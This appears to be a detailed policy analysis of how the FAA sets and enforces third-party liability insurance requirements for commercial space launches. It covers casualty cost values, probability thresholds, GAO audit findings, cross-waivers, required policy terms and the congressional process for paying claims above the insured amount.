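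The committee still wants to keep the $3 million figure. It warns that a higher figure would raise most MPLs almost in proportion and would affect smaller launch companies most, because insurance is a larger share of their cost per mission. It does not think aviation settlements are directly comparable with launch claims, and it notes that a casualty can be an injury as well as a death. But including injuries could also support a higher figure, since a person who needs care for decades can have a larger claim than the family of someone who died.

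The committee also argues that the FAA should judge the casualty cost together with the caution built into the rest of the calculation. This would be a reasonable defence of $3 million if the threshold stayed where it is. But the committee asks the FAA to give up much of that caution by moving the threshold to 1 in 1 million, and then describes the resulting MPLs as conservative enough to justify the old casualty cost. The FAA could sensibly keep a low casualty cost with a strict threshold, or relax the threshold and use a realistic casualty cost. Relaxing the threshold while keeping the low casualty cost would leave the required insurance too low for both reasons.

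An outdated casualty cost also makes the probability threshold less reliable. The FAA says third-party claims have only a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding the MPL, but that holds only if the simulated casualties would average no more than $3 million each. The problem is worst when the MPL is based on very few casualties. If the curve gave one casualty at the threshold, the licensee would need $3 million of cover, and a single award at the aviation average would exceed that by $2.2 million.

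The Department of Transportation uses a much higher figure, the "value of a statistical life" ($9.6 million in 2016), to decide whether safety measures are worth their cost. It reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $96 for a measure that cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $9.6 million, and the measure would prevent one death on average. The FAA rejects this figure for the MPL because the MPL concerns what the people responsible for an accident would owe to the victims.

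The FAA is right about this if the insurance is meant to pay legal claims. A regulator who wanted launch companies to bear the full social cost of a death would have more reason to use the higher number. The $7.5 million figure that the committee quotes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency is also a value of a statistical life, so it is no better as evidence of what courts award.

### The example with new settings

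The hypothetical rocket from the worked example has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing at least 30 casualties and a 1 in 1 million chance of causing at least 10. The table shows its MPL under the current settings and the alternatives.

| Threshold | $3 million per casualty | $6 million per casualty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 million | $90 million | $180 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $30 million | $60 million |

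The committee's proposal would cut the required insurance by two-thirds, and the Institute's would double it. Together they would lower the requirement from $90 million to $60 million. The FAA would have to value each casualty at $9 million to keep the requirement at $90 million with a threshold of 1 in 1 million.

The rocket is equally dangerous in all of these cases. At $3 million per casualty, moving the threshold raises the chance that losses exceed the insurance from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. The average loss above the insured amount rises from about $8 to about $14 per launch. This is a point in the committee's favour, because the average cost to the government would be tiny. But these averages are of little use in judging how the government would cope with an accident that did exceed the insurance.

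The two settings have different effects on other rockets. Doubling the casualty cost doubles any MPL that depends on casualties, up to the statutory ceiling. The $274 million required for Vulcan Centaur would become $548 million if casualties accounted for all of it, and the ceiling would reduce that to $500 million. At $6 million each, 84 casualties would reach the ceiling, compared with 167 now. Starship's requirement is already at the ceiling, so the higher value would not increase SpaceX's insurance. It would only raise the estimate of how much of a large loss the insurance leaves uncovered.

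The effect of a new threshold depends on the shape of the curve. In the earlier example of 100 people in one hall, the only harmful accident has a probability of 1 in 1 million, so the MPL is $300 million at either threshold. For the invented rocket, a small change in an estimated probability can change the MPL a lot. If analysts put the probability of the 30-casualty accident at 8 in 100 million instead of 9, the chance of at least 30 casualties would fall just below 1 in 10 million, and the MPL would drop from $90 million to $30 million. No one can estimate the probability of such an accident that precisely, so the exact number in today's regulation gives the threshold a false precision that the old phrase "on the order of" avoided.

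### What the FAA has done with the advice

By early December 2026, the FAA had not adopted the committee's threshold or its category for observers. It had kept the casualty cost at $3 million, as the committee wished, but had not announced a decision on the Institute's study. Years earlier, it had told Congress that it was reviewing the study and would change the figure only after public notice and comment. The committee's charter expired on 15 March 2025, according to the FAA's *Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee*.

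In October 2026 the agency proposed five changes to Part 450, the regulations on launch and reentry licences. The changes include electronic applications and fewer duplicate safety analyses. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions to Accelerate Commercial* lists no change to the MPL among them. One of three further proposals in November would let operators take a vehicle's breakup into account to rule out accidents with many casualties during an uncontrolled reentry, but it concerns safety approval and would not change the insurance threshold.

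Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA Examining 11 Rules to Streamline Commercial Space Activity* that by 7 December the FAA was considering 11 changes to Part 450. The MPL threshold is in Part 440. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, the US Department of Transportation promises a major regulatory overhaul in 2027, which may still cover the threshold.

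## Checking the calculation against outside reviews and accidents

There have been too few launches to check an MPL against accidents alone. The threshold concerns losses that should happen less than once in 10 million launches, and the United States has carried out about 1,000. An outsider can still review the method, rerun the model if the FAA allows it, or compare parts of the model with what happened when rockets failed.

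### What 1,000 launches can show

The Part 440 Aerospace Rulemaking Committee cited about 1,000 US launches without an injury to the uninvolved public to argue for lower insurance requirements. Suppose every launch had the same probability *p* of injuring someone. The chance of 1,000 launches without an injury would be (1 − *p*)^1,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The record therefore rules out only probabilities above roughly 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts this upper bound at about 3 divided by *n* after *n* trials without an event.

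That bound is 30,000 times the MPL threshold. No launch is known to have caused a loss above its MPL either, so the same bound applies to the probability of such a loss. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million launches without a loss above the MPL, or 3,000 years at the government's target of 10,000 launches a year.

The record also cannot show that MPLs are too high. The hypothetical rocket in the worked example has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hurting anyone per launch. If that estimate is right, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 launches would injure no one. If the true risk were a hundred times lower, that chance would be 99.99%, so no one could use an injury-free record to tell the two cases apart.

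FAA officials also relied on the safety record when they told auditors in 2012 that the federal tier was highly unlikely to cost anything. They and the committee may be right, but 1,000 launches are far too few to support either conclusion.

The calculation also treats all launches alike, although most of them used established rockets. A new rocket has to be judged largely on its own flights, and 14 flights without a casualty would leave an upper bound of about 19% on the chance of a casualty per flight.

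Some parts of the model are easier to test. Rockets fail often enough that anyone can compare an applicant's estimated failure probability with the results of later flights. If a company estimated a 1 in 10 chance of failure per launch, the chance of two failures in a row would be 1 in 100. If its next two launches both failed, the FAA would have good reason to ask for a new estimate.

The risk profile's estimates for small losses are also testable. A curve that gives the probability of a $500 million loss also gives the probability of a loss as small as a crushed car, and launches have damaged cars. But this test needs the whole curve, and the FAA's licence orders give only the required insurance. Even if the curve matched the record of small losses, its estimates for the largest losses would remain uncertain, because those losses depend on rare coincidences involving crowds, aircraft and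 the like.

### What the GAO reviews found

The GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the old overlay method in *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) and interviewed insurers, brokers, launch companies and two firms that model catastrophes for the insurance industry. Its broadest criticism was that the FAA estimated only a single loss scenario. Insurers normally simulate tens of thousands of events against a detailed database of the property at risk, which gives them a probability for each size of loss.

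The auditors also questioned the FAA's practice of adding a flat 50% to the cost of casualties to cover property. Catastrophe modellers usually estimate the damage to buildings first, then the number of people hurt inside them. The FAA's own 2007 review with outside consultants had advised against the flat percentage because in some cases casualties were low but forecast property losses were very large. One modeller told GAO that the FAA's method might also significantly understate casualties.

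FAA officials replied that the method was reasonable and tended to produce high figures. They said it had given a higher MPL in every comparison with alternatives, including some that assessed property values near the launch. GAO could not verify this because the officials had made the comparisons informally and kept no documentation.

The officials also doubted that a more elaborate model would be more accurate, because its probabilities would still be rough estimates. This objection is serious, because simulating thousands of accidents does not make a guessed failure rate more accurate. The objection also weakens the FAA's assurance that its MPLs were conservative, which depended on the same rough estimates.

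Outside experts disagreed about whether a credible model was possible. One thought researchers understood hurricanes much better than the factors that affect a launch. Another believed credible simulations were feasible. A third blamed the federal tier for the lack of credible models, arguing that private insurers would have had reason to develop them if they had carried the large losses themselves.

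GAO recommended that the FAA review its method periodically, document the results and consider using outside experts. The FAA then finished its move to risk profiles. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented after a briefing in September 2016, but it did not recalculate any MPLs.

Congress had meanwhile ordered the FAA to evaluate the method and GAO to assess that evaluation. The FAA's report was due in May 2016 but arrived in April 2017. GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018) concluded that the FAA's report did not fully address any of the law's three requirements.

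The law required the FAA to ensure a fair balance of risk between launch companies and the government. The FAA said a more accurate model achieved this. GAO pointed out that a new model can change the MPLs, and so shift risk between them, unless officials also reconsider the probability threshold. FAA officials had not reconsidered it, citing a lack of resources and the effort of changing a regulation.

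According to the two audits, active licences in January 2012 had an average third-party MPL of about $99 million, while the five that the FAA issued in 2016 averaged about $51 million. The rockets and sites differed, so the new method may have had little to do with the fall. If the method did cause the fall, the FAA moved a good deal of risk to taxpayers without deciding to.

After tests suggested that adding 50% to casualty losses for property damage was too much, the FAA cut the figure to 25%, which lowers the MPL by a sixth for the same number of casualties. GAO warned that any fixed percentage would be misleading in some cases. It would probably overstate property damage in a residential area, where houses are worth little compared with the cost of casualties, and would understate it if a rocket hit an empty but very expensive launch complex nearby. By July 2023, the FAA was describing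 a different procedure to the Part 440 committee, in which analysts compile the damage to structures from each simulated accident.

The FAA had considered the cost of extra work for applicants and its own analysts, but not insurance premiums or possible federal payments. Officials said companies were reluctant to share what they paid for insurance. The FAA had also consulted industry only in a limited way, mostly through discussions with its advisory committee in 2013.

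The Department of Transportation agreed with all four of GAO's 2018 recommendations. The table shows the latest status GAO lists for those four and for the 2012 recommendation.

| Recommendation | FAA's response | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012: review the method periodically | Introduced risk profiles and new software | Closed as implemented |
| 2018: re-examine the probability thresholds | Postponed several times, most recently to April 2026 | Open |
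| 2018: study the effect on premiums and federal liability | Postponed to the same date | Open |
| 2018: consult industry and insurers about costs | Set up the Part 440 committee, then postponed further work to the same date | Open |
| 2018: set a date for guidance on which tools to use | Told GAO in May 2026 that RRAT is preferable for all launches | Closed as implemented |

The three open recommendations concern who should bear the risk, and the FAA has made the least progress on them. It has repeatedly put licensing work and other regulations first, which is understandable for an office with a growing number of applications. But it has not completed a review of the thresholds since the 1990s.

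### Who can see the model

For its 2018 audit, GAO read reports by the FAA's contractors. When the companies and insurers on the Part 440 Aerospace Rulemaking Committee asked for full access to the ARCTOS reports on RRAT, the FAA refused. The committee accepted that the FAA might have legitimate reasons for refusing, but it was uneasy about relying on a tool from a single source.

The best-documented outside check of the software is NASA's 2016 verification of RESOLVE, but the FAA now prefers another program, RRAT, for every launch. The armed forces and NASA use RRAT, which is some reassurance about its debris calculations, but not about the modifications that the FAA needed for extreme events. The FAA told Congress that it assigned validation of the risk profile code to ACTA, the contractor that was completing the method.

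The committee asked the FAA to pay an independent reviewer to examine the method and develop a second tool for comparison. This is probably the most useful check available. If two teams modelled the same launch separately and got $80 million and $300 million, the gap would show how much the answer depends on the modellers' choices. The teams would also need to estimate failure probabilities separately, since two models with the same wrong input can agree and both be wrong.

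Some of the contractor's material may be commercially sensitive or subject to export controls. The FAA could still publish test cases for an invented rocket, which would reveal nothing about a real one.

### Losses that the calculation leaves out

The risk profile describes debris impacts and the explosions they cause. It generally excludes toxic clouds and distant blast effects, in which layers of air bend a blast wave back towards the ground and concentrate it far from the explosion. The FAA justifies the exclusion by citing safety requirements meant to prevent both hazards. It also told the Part 440 committee in a briefing that toxic hazards had contributed to an MPL on rare occasions.

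The justification is weaker for an MPL than for an average. An accident with a probability of 1 in 10 million is likely to involve the failure of several precautions, so the analysis should estimate how often the toxic and blast precautions would fail together with the others.

The exclusions for government property could also matter. If an explosion closed a federal pad for a year, the MPL would include the cost of rebuilding it but not the cost of delayed missions. If the government can claim for movable property that the MPL leaves out, one expensive satellite could use up the full $100 million of cover, leaving none for the fixed buildings that the FAA had counted.

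Analysts assess launch pads and other specialised buildings case by case. When one of them is the main contributor to an MPL, the insurance requirement depends on the part of the calculation that is hardest to standardise.

Some claims do not involve debris. A court may find SpaceX liable for the damage the Texas homeowners blame on its launches, but a simulation of falling fragments would not have predicted that damage.

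These omissions tend to make MPLs too low. Launch companies suspect that other assumptions make them too high, and they could be right. Without access to the model, no one outside the FAA can work out which effect is larger.

### Accidents as partial tests

The largest third-party losses from American launch failures have come from government missions, which needed no FAA licence and had no MPL. An insurance broker told GAO that a 2006 Air Force launch failure caused about $30 million of property damage. NASA put the property damage from the 2003 loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* at about $1.2 million, although the orbiter broke up over Texas and scattered debris across a wide area. GAO reported that insurers had paid some relatively small third-party claims after military and NASA failures, and none for commercial launches up to 2012.

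Both losses were well below the $99 million average MPL of the time, but either accident could have gone differently. Even ten break-ups in a row without a casualty would be compatible with a one-in-four chance of hurting someone each time.

In October 2014 an Antares rocket carrying cargo to the International Space Station failed seconds after liftoff from Wallops Island, Virginia, and exploded next to its pad. Nobody was hurt. Virginia, which owned the pad, shared the repair cost of about $15 million with NASA and the launch company, Orbital Sciences.

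The MPLs were not meant to cover that loss. The required insurance for government property covers federal but not state property, as the FAA told Congress. A spaceport that takes part in a launch is probably not a third party either. Neither required policy therefore covered this substantial loss on the ground, and the owner had to get the money from other sources.

Starship's failures are closer to the accidents that the third-party MPL describes. The first full test damaged cars in Port Isabel. When the rocket broke up on its seventh flight in January 2025, debris landed on beaches and roads in the Caribbean and damaged a vehicle, according to FOD News' *FAA Issues SAFO 26001 Warning Pilots of ‘Extreme Safety Risk’*. No injuries were reported, and it is not clear who paid for the damage. On the eighth flight, in March, the rocket lost control about nine and a half minutes after liftoff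 and scattered debris over the Bahamas.

A damaged car is third-party property, so it counts toward the MPL. SpaceX's insurance was thousands of times larger than any plausible bill for the car. An MPL measures bodily injury and property damage, so the extra fuel and delays from the diverted flights do not count unless something hits an aircraft.

The risk to those aircraft was the more important result. Internal FAA documents described a "potential extreme safety risk" to aircraft after one of the 2025 explosions, as first reported by *The Wall Street Journal* and repeated by The Air Current. In January 2026 the FAA warned pilots that debris could fall outside the areas that controllers close after a break-up. Controllers do not set up these areas over oceans or where they have no radar, though debris can fall there.

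SpaceX and the FAA know roughly when each vehicle failed and where many of the pieces landed, so they could compare the debris from these flights with the model's predictions. A published comparison would test the debris model more directly than hundreds of successful launches would.

More recent failures have added little evidence so far. Novelly mentions a 2026 mishap with United Launch Alliance's Vulcan in connection with a shortage of rockets, not damage on the ground.

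### The safety proposals of late 2026

The FAA proposed ten changes to its safety and licensing rules between October and December 2026, besides making technical corrections. None would change the MPL formula, but they could affect MPLs indirectly because the safety analysis and the insurance calculation use the same failures, debris and populations.

The October proposals mostly concern paperwork. They would combine three safety analyses into one submission and give companies more freedom to show that an alternative approach is equally safe, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*. The FAA takes much of its MPL data from these analyses, so for insurance purposes the combined version needs to keep enough detail about unlikely accidents.

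The three November proposals deal with accidents that could hurt several people at once, which also tend to determine MPL. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes the proposals in detail.

One covers vehicles that fall out of orbit naturally, without anyone controlling where they land. Operators now usually have to calculate the average number of casualties a failure would cause. They could instead show that the vehicle would break into pieces unlikely to hurt several people in a single event. The FAA argues that the pieces would spread over very large, mostly empty areas, and it expects each applicant to save about 60 hours of engineering work. The MPL should be low if the vehicle breaks up as predicted, but if a large piece survives, the operator will have skipped a calculation that might have revealed the danger.

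Another proposal would let operators switch off the ability to abort a flight during one phase and turn it back on later, but only if an abort would no longer materially reduce the risk in that phase. A rocket that fails with its abort system off may hit the ground intact and explode, instead of scattering debris from the air. The worst outcomes could be quite different even if the average harm were similar, so the FAA would need to recalculate the risk profile for that phase.

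The last of the three clarifies how to average the results of a failure. The rule limits expected casualties to 0.01 for each type of failure in each significant period of flight, counting only areas that the operator does not control. Some applicants have calculated separate figures for flights that the safety system aborts and flights that stray, while others have calculated only one. The new wording would require a single average of both.

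An average can meet the limit even when one kind of failure far exceeds it. Suppose the safety system works in 99 of 100 failures, which cause an average of 0.001 casualties, and the rocket strays in the other one, which causes an average of 0.5. The combined average is about 0.006, which meets the limit, but the average for the straying flight is fifty times the limit. A risk profile would still include that flight, so the rocket could pass the safety test and have a large MPL. The new wording would, however, be stricter for applicants who had left out straying flights altogether.

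Novelly reported that the FAA added two more proposals on 7 December. One would exempt companies from some ground safety requirements if they launch from a commercial site on government land and use federal safety services that the FAA has already approved. The exemption should not change pre-flight MPLs much if the federal services work as well as the requirements they replace.

The other would exclude launch company staff from a required assessment of harm from debris, so that it covers only the general public. Staff are not third parties, so they do not count towards the company's MPL anyway. But if the risk to them currently counts towards a fixed limit on total risk, excluding it would let a launch pose more risk to the public and still pass, and that extra risk would belong in the MPL.

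### More aircraft near falling debris

The FAA has already made a more consequential change. Before each launch or reentry, it marks out aircraft hazard areas, which *JO 1000.30* (2023) defines as airspace where debris would expose people on board to more than a set level of risk. The agency keeps all aircraft out of the most dangerous parts but allows some through the outer parts.

Until this year, no more than 6,412 aircraft could cross those outer parts in any 12 months. The limit was meant to give 95% confidence that launch and reentry debris would cause no fatal aircraft accident in 80 years. The FAA's Executive Safety Council removed it on 8 June 2026 (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy*).

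At 6,412 aircraft a year, there would be about 513,000 crossings in 80 years. A 5% chance of at least one fatal accident over that period implies an average risk of about 1 in 10 million per crossing. That is a hundred times the normal limit for a single hazard in FAA's *Order JO 1000.45* (2024), which is 1 in a billion. If the number of crossings rose tenfold at the same average risk, the chance of at least one fatal accident in 80 years would rise to about 40%.

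The implied risk per crossing happens to equal the MPL threshold, so exposing a single aircraft to that risk would make a fatal crash a reasonably expected loss for the launch. If 6,412 crossings were divided evenly among 217 launches, each launch would expose about 30 aircraft and have about a 3 in 1 million chance of causing a fatal accident, which is 30 times the threshold. The actual risk may be far lower, because this estimate assumes that the FAA used its whole allowance and that the average crossing was as dangerous as the allowance permitted.

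If the estimate is even roughly right, MPLs for launches near busy air routes should often include the loss of an aircraft. A crash that killed 167 people would reach the ceiling. The FAA's descriptions of the model to Congress and the Part 440 committee mention people in the open and in buildings, but not people in aircraft. The FAA should say whether it counts them, especially now that it has removed the limit on how many aircraft can cross the outer areas.

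Starship's required insurance is already at the ceiling, so the answer would not change it. Any additional risk to aircraft would fall on the federal tier and, above that tier's cap, on whoever was liable.

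## Buying the insurance and exchanging waivers

Before starting any licensed work, the licensee must show the FAA that it can pay claims up to the required amounts. Operators usually do this by buying insurance, as a space lawyer explains in Ground Based Space Matters' *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”*. The licensee must also exchange waivers with the other participants, in which they all agree not to sue one another.

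A licensee must normally send the FAA proof of insurance and the signed waivers at least 30 days before the work begins. The insurer signs a certificate that lists any exclusions, a company officer certifies that the policy meets the requirements, and the broker gives a written opinion that it does. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a licensee that does not comply can lose its licence and face civil penalties.

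The Part 440 Aerospace Rulemaking Committee would drop the broker's opinion as redundant, because the licensee and the FAA must both check the insurance anyway. An episode from 1997 supports dropping it. After a Delta rocket failed that January on a government mission and damaged property at Cape Canaveral, officials looked harder at the certificates that commercial licensees had filed. The industry, it turned out, had not understood that its policies had to cover injuries to government workers and employees of government contractors, although the agency had intended this since 1989. Brokers would probably not have caught the error, since one of them, Marsh & McLennan, told the FAA that insurers had long believed the government and its contractors were responsible for such claims.

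The committee also wants the FAA to stop judging insurers' reputations and to rely on the regulators that license them. This is riskier, because the committee's draft would accept an insurer licensed in any foreign country, even one with a very weak regulator, provided the insurer submitted to American courts. Marsh & McLennan had warned that insurers of doubtful solvency might offer cheap cover and then be unable to pay.

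### What the policy must contain

An ordinary liability policy gives the insurer several grounds for paying late, paying less or not paying at all. The regulations remove most of these grounds.

| Required term | What could otherwise go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The insurer pays from the first dollar of loss | A licensee short of cash might not pay its deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder bears |
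| An unpaid premium or a broken condition does not void the policy | One company's mistake could leave every other participant uninsured |
| The insurer must pay even if an insured party goes bankrupt | The accident could ruin the company and end its cover |
| The full limit applies separately to each occurrence | One accident could use up the money for the next |
| The policy names each exclusion | The FAA might discover a gap only after an accident |
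| The policy pays before any other insurance | Insurers could argue over who owes what share |
| The insurer gives up its right to recover the money from other insured parties | The insurer could pay the victims and then sue a contractor |

The licensee can have a deductible if it puts that amount in escrow or otherwise proves that the money is available to pay claims. A separate limit applies to each accident rather than each victim, so fifty people injured in one explosion would share a single limit.

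The wording of the protection against broken policy conditions still appears to let an insurer refuse cover to the party that broke the condition, though not to anyone else. If the licensee broke it and was solely liable for the accident, victims might have to rely on the licensee's own assets.

A single policy must protect the licensee, its customers, the government and all their contractors, along with the employees of each and any space flight participants, meaning passengers who are neither crew nor government astronauts. The U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* ends the requirement to cover these participants on 30 September 2028.

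If debris hit a town and its residents sued both the launch company and the satellite's owner, the same insurer would pay the claims against both. This makes good use of a small insurance market, because dozens of companies need not each buy cover against the same accident. But the companies all share one limit, and if claims used it up, none of them would have any cover left under the policy.

Space policies normally exclude nuclear material. A licensee whose policy has such an exclusion must certify that it cannot buy the missing cover at a reasonable cost, and the federal government may then pay the excluded claims. In the 1990s three launch companies warned the FAA that insurers might stop offering another required term, the protection against broken policy conditions. The agency replied that licensees could then ask it to waive the requirement.

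### When cover starts and ends

Coverage begins when the licensed activity begins. For ground work, it lasts until the licensed work at the site is complete. For flight, the end date depends on the type of mission.

| Activity | When the required flight cover ends |
| --- | --- |
| Orbital launch | 30 days after the payload separates or should have separated, or 30 days after ignition, whichever is later |
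| Suborbital launch | When the motor has landed and the crew has recovered the payload, or when the FAA's risk analysis indicates that the danger is small enough, whichever is later |
| Reentry | 30 days after the reentry flight begins |
| Aborted reentry that leaves the vehicle in orbit | When the FAA's risk analysis indicates that the danger is small enough |

The FAA originally wanted the power to extend insurance cover after a failed orbital launch. Early in its licensing programme, a satellite belonging to Intelsat, an international telecommunications organisation, stayed attached to the second stage of a Titan rocket. The agency told the licensee to extend its insurance if the satellite and stage had not fallen back to Earth within 30 days. They came down within three weeks, so nobody found out whether the agency could enforce the demand or whether an insurer would have agreed.

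Launch companies objected that such extensions would be costly or impossible to buy. The FAA dropped the idea in 1998, though it acknowledged that the United States could be liable under the space treaties long after a launch and that Arianespace protected its customers for three years. The required insurance may therefore not cover the damage if a stranded rocket stage falls on a house after two months, but whoever is legally responsible still owes the damages.

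The required insurance also leaves out contamination that builds up over years. The FAA limited environmental coverage to sudden consequences, such as fuel spills and toxic releases, because nobody could trace gradual damage to a particular launch.

### Deposits, guarantees and other substitutes

The law also lets a licensee prove its ability to pay without buying insurance. The licensee must then file 60 days ahead instead of 30 and explain in detail how it would cover claims. Some licensees have deposited the entire MPL in an account. The Part 440 Aerospace Rulemaking Committee complains that the FAA treats other methods as unacceptable until the company justifies them, and it wants the regulations to name four:

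- **Letter of credit:** a bank promises to pay.
- **Surety bond:** an outside company promises to pay if the licensee does not.
- **Parent guarantee:** the company that owns the licensee promises to pay.
- **Financial self-test:** the licensee shows that its own finances are strong enough.

Operators of hazardous waste sites can already use methods like these, but the methods do not protect victims equally well. With a letter of credit or a surety bond, the money comes from an outside firm that the accident has not harmed, while a self-test relies on a company that has just lost a rocket and may be unable to fly again for months. A parent company may have the same problem if launches are most of its business. The committee's draft would even accept a licensee's "ability to obtain" enough money, which could disappear after a bad accident. The FAA has good reason to be suspicious of self-tests,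 but much less reason to make companies argue for using a bank's letter of credit.

Cash deposits are safe for the public but expensive for the company, especially if it cannot get the money back. The regulations do not specify how the FAA releases a deposit after a mishap. According to the committee, one published licence requires the company, in consultation with the FAA, to leave enough in the account to cover the estimated damage, but includes no procedure for agreeing on the estimate.

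The committee proposes that the licensee send the FAA a certificate stating where the vehicle came down, how far debris spread, and what injuries and damage it knows of. The licensee would keep enough on deposit to cover those losses and withdraw the rest unless the FAA objected by a set deadline of at most 30 days. The committee takes the 30-day period from the FAA's explanation of how long insurance should last, but the FAA was estimating how long it takes to learn that a launch has gone wrong. People may need much longer to discover damage and make a claim.

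Suppose a company deposits $100 million, estimates the damage from an accident at $2 million and withdraws the other $98 million. If claims later reach $10 million, victims would have to pursue the company for the missing $8 million. An insurer whose policy covered the date of the accident would normally still have to pay. The FAA could reduce this risk by releasing the money in stages and checking the company's estimate independently.

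### Who gives up claims against whom

The launch company, its customer and the US government each promise not to sue the other two. The launch company's contractors and subcontractors are supposed to sign similar promises, as are the customer's contractors, subcontractors and customers. The FAA signs for the government and the government's contractors. The public is not a party to any of these promises.

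| Participant | Losses it agrees to bear |
| --- | --- |
| Launch company | Its own property and harm to its employees |
| Customer | Its satellite or other property, and harm to its employees |
| Their contractors and subcontractors | Their own property and harm to their employees |
| US government | Damage to its range property above the required property insurance, and harm to its personnel above the required liability insurance |
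| Space flight participants | Their own injuries and property |

These promises hold even if another participant was careless. If the launch company's contractor negligently wrecks a satellite, the satellite's owner cannot sue the contractor or the launch company for the damage. The owner keeps any rights in its launch contract, such as a free replacement flight. The waivers do not apply to wilful misconduct.

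Individual employees do not sign away their claims. An engineer at the launch company who is injured by the customer's negligence can accept workers' compensation from her employer and may also be able to sue the customer. If she wins, her employer must reimburse the customer. Passengers, by contrast, waive their own claims against the government and, at least until September 2028, against the licensee.

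Government workers can sue too, but the licensee's insurance covers their claims because the FAA treats them as third parties. Orbital Sciences said in the 1990s that this could double the cost of its insurance. The committee argues that the FAA has misread the law, which makes every party to the waiver, including the government, responsible for its own employees. The U.S. Code does include that provision, but it also requires the Secretary of Transportation to protect the government from the cost of injuries to its personnel. The FAA's reading is at least practical, since an injured worker can collect from an insurer without waiting for Congress.

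The system depends on waivers throughout the contracting chain, but the FAA signs only the main agreement and does not review the ones further down. A company that fails to get a waiver from its contractor must cover the cost if that contractor sues another participant. The FAA has also made exceptions, as in 2012, when it excused customers on SpaceX's flights to the International Space Station from signing because they already had suitable agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service.

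The waivers don't affect the public's claims, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. A family whose house burns down in a launch accident can sue the launch company, the satellite's owner, a parts supplier or all three. Under the U.S. Code, they must sue in federal court.

### How waivers protect the insurance and weaken incentives

Suppose a rocket explodes just after liftoff. The explosion destroys a $300 million satellite, does $60 million of damage to a government launch pad, breaks $1 million of windows in a nearby town, and injures a government worker who wins $1 million in court. The licensee has $40 million of insurance for government property.

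The waivers stop the satellite's owner from suing for $300 million and competing with the townspeople for the launch company's money. The owner instead bears that loss or claims on its own satellite insurance. The property insurer pays $40 million for the pad, and the government absorbs the other $20 million. The liability insurer pays only $2 million, for the windows and the worker.

Waivers therefore remove the most likely claims and leave the insurance to cover government personnel and people who had no part in the launch. In 1998 the FAA estimated that covering the participants' other employees would raise the required liability insurance by $12 million to $54 million, depending on the rocket and site. It assumed that an accident would kill or injure half of those exposed. The increase was small compared with the $500 million ceiling, but the FAA doubted that insurers would accept the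 extra claims.

The drawback is that a careless participant escapes part of the cost of the damage it causes. The FAA conceded this and predicted that companies would therefore hire only responsible partners for dangerous work. That prediction is plausible for a launch company, which loses its own rocket in most accidents and needs customers for the next one. It is less convincing for a small supplier whose faulty valve destroys a $300 million satellite. The supplier may lose a contract, but the satellite's owner cannot make it pay for the damage.

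Insurance has a similar effect on claims from the public. The insurer pays a negligent contractor's share of a claim and cannot recover the money from the contractor. The payout goes on the licensee's claims record and may raise the price of its next policy. This gives the licensee a reason to supervise its own contractors, but as Orbital Sciences pointed out, it has no direct control over the government's contractors.

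### When insurance costs too much

The required insurance can be lower than the MPL if cover is not "available on the world market at reasonable cost." The FAA decides what cost is reasonable, but neither the statute nor the regulations define the term.

The Part 440 Aerospace Rulemaking Committee proposes borrowing a test from federal purchasing rules, under which a cost is reasonable if a prudent person in a competitive business would pay it. Under the proposal, a premium would be reasonable if it were within the normal range for similar activities outside the space industry, and unreasonable if paying it left the company unable to compete in the global launch market.

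These two standards can conflict, because a premium that is normal for the risk may still be more than a struggling company can afford. The comparison with other industries at least concerns the price of insurance, whereas the competitiveness standard depends on the buyer's finances, which are unrelated to how many people its rocket could hurt.

Suppose two rockets fly over the same town and each has an MPL of $200 million. Insurers offer both companies full cover for $1 million per launch, or half for $400,000. One company charges $70 million for a launch and can easily pay for full cover. The other charges $8 million and shows that a $1 million premium would drive its customers to a foreign rival. Under the competitiveness standard, the FAA could require only $100 million of insurance from the second company. The townspeople would face the same danger from both rockets but have half as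 much insurance behind one of them, and payment of the next $100 million would depend on Congress. A price cut by a subsidised foreign rocket company could also lead the FAA to require less insurance.

The committee is right that companies need a clearer rule, and that insurance becomes disproportionately expensive as the amount approaches the most that insurers can supply. The FAA could instead compare quotes from several insurers with what they charge other operators for the same amount of cover against a similar risk. The required amount could then fall when insurance was scarce for everyone, but not because a particular company had low profits.

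## Paying claims above the insured amount

Section 50915 of title 51 of the U.S. Code sets out how claims above the required insurance reach Congress, and the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* reprints it because part of it governs Senate procedure. The FAA's rule on these payments is section 440.19 of the Code of Federal Regulations. No claim is known to have gone through this process.

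### From the accident to the vote

If a rocket with $100 million of required insurance breaks up over a town and causes $1 billion of harm, the licensee must promptly tell the FAA that claims have passed $100 million or are likely to. For each claim, it must give the nature, cause and amount, and name anyone else who may be liable. The Secretary of Transportation must then survey the damage and its causes and report to Congress.

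The government can take part in defending any lawsuit. This protects taxpayers, because a company that expects the Treasury to pay the amount above its insurance has less reason to fight a claim. The FAA must also approve any part of a settlement that the government would pay. The Secretary can withhold a payment by certifying that the amount is unreasonable, but must accept an amount that a court has finally decided. A final judgment therefore gives a victim a stronger claim to payment than a settlement does, though it may take years longer to obtain.

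The President must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days after a court determination indicates that total liability may exceed the required insurance. The FAA prepares the plan, which gives the total value of the claims, recommends where the money should come from and includes any legislation needed. If the licensee settled every claim out of court, nothing in section 50915 would start the 90-day period, even though the section allows federal money for settlements.

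The Senate has 60 days of continuous session to consider a plan that needs new money or legal authority. If its committee has not reported a resolution approving the plan after 20 days, a senator who favours the resolution can move to take it away from the committee. Floor debate is limited to 10 hours, so a minority of senators could not block the resolution by refusing to end debate, as they normally can with a bill, and a simple majority would be enough to pass it.

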